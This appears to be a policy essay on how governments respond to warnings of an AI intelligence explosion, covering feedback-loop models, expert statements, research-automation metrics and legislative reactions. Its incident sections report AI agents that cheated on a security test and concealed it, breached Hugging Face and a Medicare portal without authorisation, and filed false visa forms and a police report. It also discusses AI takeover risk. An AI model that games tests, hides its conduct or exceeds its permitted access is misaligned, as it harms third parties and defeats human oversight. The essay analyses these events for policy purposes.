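# Would governments slow down or speed up on warning of an intelligence explosion?

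## What a warning would say and what governments could do about it

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) quotes his argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good was speculating, but the companies at the frontier of AI now use their own systems to write most of their code, and they aim to automate the research as well.

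A government that receives a credible warning that such an acceleration is near or under way might hold development back, or it might fund the work, take control of it and race to finish ahead of other states. It is not obvious which it would do, because officials can see the same news as a danger or as a prize. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect research by AI to bring drugs that greatly lengthen healthy life and enough wealth to give everyone the comforts of a billionaire. In the same few years, they expect new weapons of mass destruction and a risk that misaligned AI, or whoever controls the most advanced AI, overpowers everyone else.

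People who know the industry well already disagree about which reading policy should follow. After AI agents carried out several hacking incidents in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

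### How the feedback loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the warning. The group consists of academics and policy researchers, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They concentrate on software. Better chips also speed up AI research, but they usually take years to design and manufacture, whereas a developer can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once.

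The loop starts when a developer has a system that does research tasks as well as an expert. The developer runs many copies of it in parallel. The copies find better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways of running AI, which the developer uses to build a successor. The successor is more able and needs less computing power, so the same computers can run more copies that do better research, and they produce the next system sooner.

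Chan and colleagues estimate that that first workforce would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and they divide that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models have used on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ now. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do.

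Earlier technologies also helped speed up their own development, as when engineers use better chips to run better chip-design software. But people still did most of the work between one generation and the next. As AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

### Whether progress would accelerate or fade

A larger research workforce may not speed up progress, because ideas get harder to find. Economists measure the balance between these effects with the returns to research effort, *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines *r* using doublings: if doubling the research input doubles software quality, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples quality, *r* is 2. In a fully automated laboratory, the number of researchers grows in proportion to software quality.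 If *r* is above 1, doubling the workforce improves software enough to more than double the workforce again, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each round adds less than the last and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

Chan and colleagues write the relation as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of the software, E is the effective amount of research labour, λ measures the gain from adding labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). It therefore rises over time only if λ is larger than β, which means that *r*, defined as λ divided by β, is above 1.

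Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging over the three fields, Chan and colleagues get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, so after about a year and a half software would be improving ten times as fast as it is today.

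That result assumes full automation, a constant *r*, and no other bottleneck. The estimates of *r* are also imprecise. The 90% credible interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models, and elsewhere it extends down to about 0.7 and 0.4. Counting papers also misses ideas that cross from one field to another. Computing power was growing very fast during the period measured, so some of the progress attributed to researchers' ideas may have come from better hardware.

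Diminishing returns, which *r* is meant to capture, are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. The sharpest disagreement is over another, compute, which is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if a laboratory multiplies its researchers but not its computers, *r* falls to a third of its value under one standard assumption about how labour and compute combine. That puts *r* below 1 in all three fields. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies the same problem using data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude from that work that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but that nobody outside the laboratories has the data to show whether they must.

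Some research tasks may also resist automation and hold up everything that depends on them. Automating the rest fast enough could in principle overcome this, but Chan and colleagues have no data on which tasks would resist automation. The remaining friction is the time it takes to train a frontier model, which can be three months or more however clever the researchers are. Ord's analysis centres on this delay, which he calls the generation time. He shows that if the time for one trip round the loop cannot shrink towards zero, capabilities cannot grow without limit by a fixed date, whatever the size of each improvement.

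Ord's result matters to anyone judging a warning, because writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress squeezed into months. An economist can rule out the first without ruling out the second, which is the one a government would have to deal with.

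Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on a standard index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though it has been rising recently. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them add that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". Sceptics such as Luis Garicano and Alex Imas answer that every unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, an argument that the economics writer Noah Smith sets out in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The evidence is thin enough that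 one researcher, Parker Whitfill, co-wrote the main estimates of *r*, the study of compute and the 15% threshold.

### Four forms of warning

A warning could reach a government as an expert statement, a capability metric, an incident, or intelligence about a rival.

Expert statements come with a recommendation. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, gave three lectures in November 2026, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He expects much faster gains in AI within a year or two and thinks developers should probably slow down now. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote the same month that "Superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls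 to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). Officials have to take such statements largely on trust, and they can usually find another expert who disagrees.

A capability metric is a number that tracks what AI can do, such as the length of the tasks it completes or its share of a laboratory's research. It seems less a matter of opinion, but somebody still has to decide which value is alarming. Anthropic's safety policy sets one such value at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says she thinks the company has passed it. She relies on a METR study that found capabilities improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). Chan and colleagues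 have a different threshold in mind. A company can double its pace with the help of AI and still have a loop that would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips. Outsiders are also poorly placed to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative.

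Incidents are easier for officials to grasp than growth models. In July 2026, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident is evidence about whether people can control AI systems, but it doesn't show how fast research is moving.

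Intelligence about a rival would be a report that another state, or a company under its protection, has automated its research or is about to. It is the only one of the four warnings that concerns somebody else's progress, which a government cannot slow by holding back at home. Chan and colleagues write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military advantage into a decisive lead, large enough to override its rivals' defences, and that the mere prospect might tempt those rivals to strike first or threaten to.

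### The range of responses

The options open to a government run from stopping development to a crash programme, and some of them are aimed abroad.

| Response | What the government does | Effect on pace | Who decides about development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Forbids further growth of frontier capabilities, for a time or indefinitely | Stops it | Government |
| Pacing | Limits how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or orders pauses at set levels | Slows it | Developers, within a public limit |
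| Mandatory oversight | Requires reports, outside auditors or tests before internal use | None by itself | Developers, with the state watching |
| No change | Leaves existing rules in place | None | Developers |
| Funding | Provides money, chips or electricity, or removes rules | Speeds it up | Mostly developers |
| Takeover | Commandeers laboratories or starts a national project | Either way | Government |
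| Sabotage of a rival | Damages or disrupts another state's AI programme | Slows the rival | Unchanged at home |

Of the measures governments could take, only a halt and pacing always count as restraint, meaning government action that slows the growth of frontier capabilities. Smith doubts that pacing is worth much because, if a threshold for an intelligence explosion exists, halving the speed of progress would only move the date from, say, 2032 to 2037. He does not believe that governments could bring about a complete halt, and he quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that laws against such machines would merely ensure "that someone else will get them first". Smith's objection to pacing is a good one if the slowdown ends when the explosion begins. It is weaker against a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, because that limit would still apply after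 the threshold if someone could enforce it. Chan and colleagues list such a limit among the measures to consider. Christiano also sees value in delay, because he wants to use the extra years to build the security and governance that would let people slow AI development later, when it matters more.

Most forms of restraint depend on mandatory oversight, though oversight does not itself slow anything. A government that cannot see what laboratories are doing cannot tell when to act or identify a particular research run to pause. Chan and colleagues urge governments to prepare oversight tools in advance, because progress during an explosion would be too fast for ordinary policymaking.

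Takeover is the hardest response to classify as slowing down or speeding up. A state that seizes its laboratories could shut down their most dangerous work or merge them into a single programme and push it as hard as possible, and the legal step might be identical in both cases. "Slow down or speed up" therefore combines two questions, who controls development and how fast it goes, which a government can answer separately. The United States has recently combined some control with speed. Trump stresses winning the AI race against China and has signed orders to limit regulation by the states, while developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, as described in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). A government could take much more control at home and still race against other countries. It could also impose a general pause while leaving every laboratory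 in private hands. Chan and colleagues mention a less welcome combination, in which officials use badly drafted safety powers to slow research at every company except a favoured one.

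## How governments have answered expert warnings

Expert statements have the longest record of the four kinds of warning. Scientists and AI companies have issued a series of these statements since March 2023. Most included a request, which can be compared with what governments did.

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. No government imposed one, and no leading laboratory announced a pause.

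Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but made no specific request of governments. Politicians received it much more warmly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in an October speech in which he also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

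President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test frontier models. These measures increased oversight but did not limit the pace of development. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. The signers included Hinton and Bengio, as well as former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. No government adopted the ban. In December Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws.

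### The warnings of 2026

The next large statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the companies on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to deliberately slow AI progress, according to the extract in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, but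 wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone did.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The most direct official support came from individual legislators. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the letter and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, 2026). In September, New York state legislators responded with a letter calling on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, arguing that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (New York State Assembly, 2026).

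Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and said that developers should slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps, and each needed something from governments:

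- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need legal support from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

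Trump rejected CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told journalists at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. He then wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, according to Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies*, although Beijing also dismissed Amodei's proposal. In Congress, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. House Democrats met to discuss AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged an expert briefing for his colleagues, according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, which cites an Associated Press report. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council, where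 the United States and China can each veto binding measures.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the paper by Chan and colleagues that sets out the feedback loop, followed on 28 September. Only four of its 22 authors list a company affiliation, and the company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. The 22 include Bengio, Hinton and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The paper is politically cautious for its subject. It calls for neither a ban nor an immediate slowdown, and most of its proposals are steps that policymakers "should consider".

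Chan and colleagues' first priority is for companies to report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide spending between people and computers, and what incidents occur inside their laboratories. Existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues also want powers to constrain an intelligence explosion, war games to rehearse one, and clarity about whether a state would try to deter another from starting one. A government could require the reporting without believing that an explosion was coming. The next day Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding.

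In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Paul Christiano was more alarmed. In lectures that month he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years, meaning that nobody could stop them. He thought that much of the risk lay further off, but that some of it was immediate (Christiano and Wiblin). According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Christiano also advises the US government's AI standards centre, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

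### Why officials could discount the warnings

Some of the best-known experts disagree with the signatories. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, argues that language models learn to predict text and lack the understanding of the physical world that reasoning and planning require. The French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that he still considers them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In 2024 he compared worrying about controlling superhuman AI to demanding safety rules in 1925 for jets that would carry hundreds of people across oceans. His point is serious for legislators because engineers made jets safe by working on actual jets.

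Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models remain unreliable when a problem differs from their training data, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counted as artificial general intelligence. But he also signed the pause letter in 2023 and urged the US Senate that spring to create an agency for AI. Officials who doubt the forecasts can cite him, but his views give them little support for leaving the industry alone.

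In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), technologist and investor Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's models have made no clear progress on real research tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is about to take over research. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which is evidence against his view, but the finding covers only one company.

Officials also had reason to ask what the signatories stood to gain. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and now co-chair of his science and technology council, has pressed this point since 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes him accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to their own advantage. Strict rules could protect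 large developers from competition by requiring testing and approval that start-ups cannot afford. Sacks likened one proposal for a regulator to a vehicle licensing office, where models would queue for tests while China pulled ahead.

After Amodei's September essay, Sacks also wrote that if the unreleased models are frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should do it and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel, and he said that METR, which would supply some of the evaluators, was too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

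The companies reply that whoever slows down alone loses ground to a less careful competitor. They need the government's help for a joint slowdown, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. The reply is sound, but it does not explain why a company could not slow down briefly. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The industry has also not always lobbied for the rules it says it wants. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That looks more like a preference for warnings over obligations than like regulatory capture, but it undermines the warnings just as much.

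Both sides have commercial interests, which do not settle whether their claims are true. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win large customers. Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, sells the chips that AI companies buy. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Sacks's venture firm has a multibillion-dollar portfolio that includes many AI start-ups, and that officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. The charge of commercial motive has little force against Bengio and the other academics, who have no frontier company to protect. It applies best to particular rules, such as an approval process that only the largest developers could afford.

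The remaining difficulty is timing. The statements of 2023 gave no dates, and those of 2026 do, but their numbers are hard to use. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. These are estimates of different events, and Christiano says such figures are not based on a model or a comparable set of cases. A year without a takeover would not show he was wrong, since he thinks that outcome is much more likely. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even defining the start of an intelligence explosion precisely is an unsolved problem.

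### Not hearing, not believing, not acting

Scholars of surprise attacks and disasters have studied why warnings fail. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that the United States had plenty of evidence of Japanese intentions in 1941, but that analysts could not pick it out from a mass of irrelevant and contradictory reports. In *Warnings* (2017), the former US national security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy examined experts who were right but ignored. One cause they identify is that people struggle to believe in a disaster that has never happened. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* that leaders who receive a warning are more often at fault than the analysts who supply it. Warnings are usually ambiguous, the drawbacks of responding are certain, and false alarms make leaders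 slower to respond the next time.

Governments have heard the warnings about AI. Altman and Marcus testified to the Senate in 2023. A year later, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024) that governments across the world had already acknowledged the risks, including loss of control. Wohlstetter's problem could still arise, because the best evidence of an intelligence explosion would be held by companies that have little obligation to share it.

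Disbelief explains more, especially among top US officials since 2025. Trump told an audience in September that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks calls the fears overblown, but he has also called loss of control a legitimate worry and concedes that he does not see what the companies see in their laboratories.

Officials below the president responded differently. In May 2026, Sacks persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. According to the Hindustan Times, this dismayed the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on the banking system. They got Trump to sign a weaker version, and they and other officials then met almost daily to discuss the risks. Yet in September Bessent, who evidently believed that AI was dangerous, publicly rejected restraint. He said "We can't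 pause" because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters".

Failure to act therefore fits the record best, with disbelief as an additional obstacle in Washington since 2025. Sunak had likewise quoted the warning of extinction in 2023 and declined to regulate. Governments did build testing institutes, and in 2026 the Trump administration restricted the release of several frontier models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials acted when a finished model could do something dangerous, such as finding flaws in widely used software, and not when experts forecast that progress would become too fast.

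### The case for waiting

Some of this inaction was reasonable. Amodei himself says that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, and researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He is not a neutral judge, since his company was competing to build better models then, but his point is strong. A government that had imposed a six-month halt would have gained little and, if Betts is right about false alarms, would have had less authority to impose another. Delay also does harm. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

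By late 2026 the argument for waiting had weakened but not disappeared. The estimates behind predictions of an intelligence explosion are still imprecise, and an official who doubts them and fears China can defend refusing to slow down. Refusing to collect the data that would settle the matter is much harder to defend. If LeCun and Naam are right, reports on automated research would help show it without slowing development much. Even Sacks supports some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors are truly independent, according to a Bloomberg interview reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).

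A government that waits for conclusive evidence may also find that slowing down has become more dangerous. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that once a laboratory has built very powerful AI, a delay for safety reasons would give others time to steal it or the techniques behind it.

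## Incidents and measurements as triggers for government action

In the second half of 2026, officials who wanted firmer evidence than expert opinion received two kinds. AI companies published figures on how much of their research AI was doing, and AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The figures are more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion because they measure how far AI has taken over the work of improving AI, but governments responded almost entirely to the break-ins.

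### What the measurements track

Anthropic's index measures the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reported a share of under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, while Chan and colleagues start the rise from 1% in March. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends on one Claude model's rating of another's contribution. In October, METR looked into the company's acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions left outsiders with little information to check the 26% figure.

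OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company has reached a milestone, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI defined the milestone, collected the data and used an AI system to judge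 whether tasks had succeeded.

An outside organisation, METR, runs the time-horizon test. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure with the tasks it had. The independent measure therefore reached its limit just as the companies' own figures began to climb. The test also measures what a model can do and does not directly measure how fast a laboratory is moving.

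Even an accurate productivity figure has to be converted into a rate of progress, and experts do this very differently. Anthropic credited Mythos with making its staff about four times as productive, and estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses instead that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' labour would be enough. An official given the fourfold figure could therefore conclude that the doubling was far off or that it had nearly happened.

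No government has publicly tied an action to any of these numbers. OpenAI itself wants a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards automated research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). The closest to an official response came in November, when two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives outlined a SAFE AI Act. It would make companies disclose their autonomous research and development, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Officials would then have the numbers, but the bill would not set a threshold for action.

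### Break-ins by AI agents

The breach of Hugging Face in July was larger than OpenAI's first disclosure suggested. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security test, and that roughly 700 of them eventually joined the attack. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to conceal it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The attack grew out of the attempt to conceal the cheating, and seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. METR's knowledge is limited because two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May (MeriTalk, *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face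 Security Incident*).

The Australian case took less skill and went undisclosed for much longer. In June an OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data got into private files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September, through a public email inbox (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor, and the files held only general data. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the email. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

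Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three companies during security tests. Meta later reported a breach too, and Congress has also examined hacks by Google's models. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form and sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing (TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*). The department processed none of the applications.

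These events caused little damage, and experts disagree about how much they reveal. In lectures published with Wiblin, Christiano argues that the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours light regulation, told the House Oversight Committee that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people built the test environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs. The two accounts are compatible, but they support different remedies. Liability and better security are the answer if the cause is careless testing, while slowing down starts to look reasonable if the cause is the way current training shapes AI systems.

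### What governments did, and how quickly

The table counts days from OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, except where it gives another starting point.

| Date (2026) | Trigger | Government | Action | Days elapsed | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Hugging Face breach | None; OpenAI acted alone | Shut down a training service, then paused some training for two weeks | 1 day before disclosure | Slowed the affected models |
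| 31 July | Breaches by OpenAI and Anthropic agents | European Union | Confirmed talks with both companies | 10 | None |
| 29 August | Safety concerns, and powers in force since 2 August | European Union | First binding information requests to developers | 39 | None |
| 9 September | Hugging Face breach | United States, Senate | Opened a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI | 50 | None |
| 30 September | Hugging Face breach | United States, Senate | Held a hearing on "rogue AI" | 71 | None |
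| 6 October | Medicare portal breach | Australia, parliament | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | At most 35 from OpenAI's notice | None |
| October | Visa forms and false police report | United States, White House | Told companies to report incidents and repair harm | Days from Anthropic's notice | None |
| 14 October | Safety incidents at several companies | United States, Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | 85 | None |
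| 10 November | Medicare portal breach | Australia | Accepted 18 recommendations, including a new regulator | 41 to 70 from OpenAI's notice | None so far |
| 2 December | Breaches by several companies' agents | United States, House | Held a hearing; Democrats promised investigations and rules | 134 | None |

The European Union moved first because it already had a law. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and used them within the month to send developers requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Developers have to answer these requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The Commission later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

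The AI Act has a gap where an intelligence explosion would begin, before a model leaves its developer. Some lawyers say that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the European market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, a developer whose agents stay inside the test environment could automate all of its research without triggering the rules. The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, was also somewhat suspicious of companies' warnings, as others had been of expert statements. She said that companies' talk of human extinction might be marketing, but added that a company which thinks its system very dangerous should not release it (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und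 Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

Australia went furthest towards new law. Albanese's government said it would create a regulator that could evaluate models independently and fine companies, and would consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from doing harm. The recommendation on incidents is more cautious than the announcement, asking the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the government did not publish the review's findings (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). A parliamentary committee had also asked for independent experts inside the leading companies.

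In the United States, most of the government's activity was investigative, and its link to the incidents is weaker than it appears from the dates. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have started it, although the later subpoenas asked about safety incidents. The White House demanded that companies report incidents but named no penalty. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, as saying that the government should be the "cop on the beat" but was "not holding people back". The companies' main commitments are still those in the voluntary White House Accord.

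In 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*) in response to their capabilities, not to an incident. The controls delayed the use of the finished models but did not limit how quickly Anthropic could build the next ones.

### The companies paused first

OpenAI slowed some of its own work before any government asked. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used to train models, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it confined its unreleased model Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that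 Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

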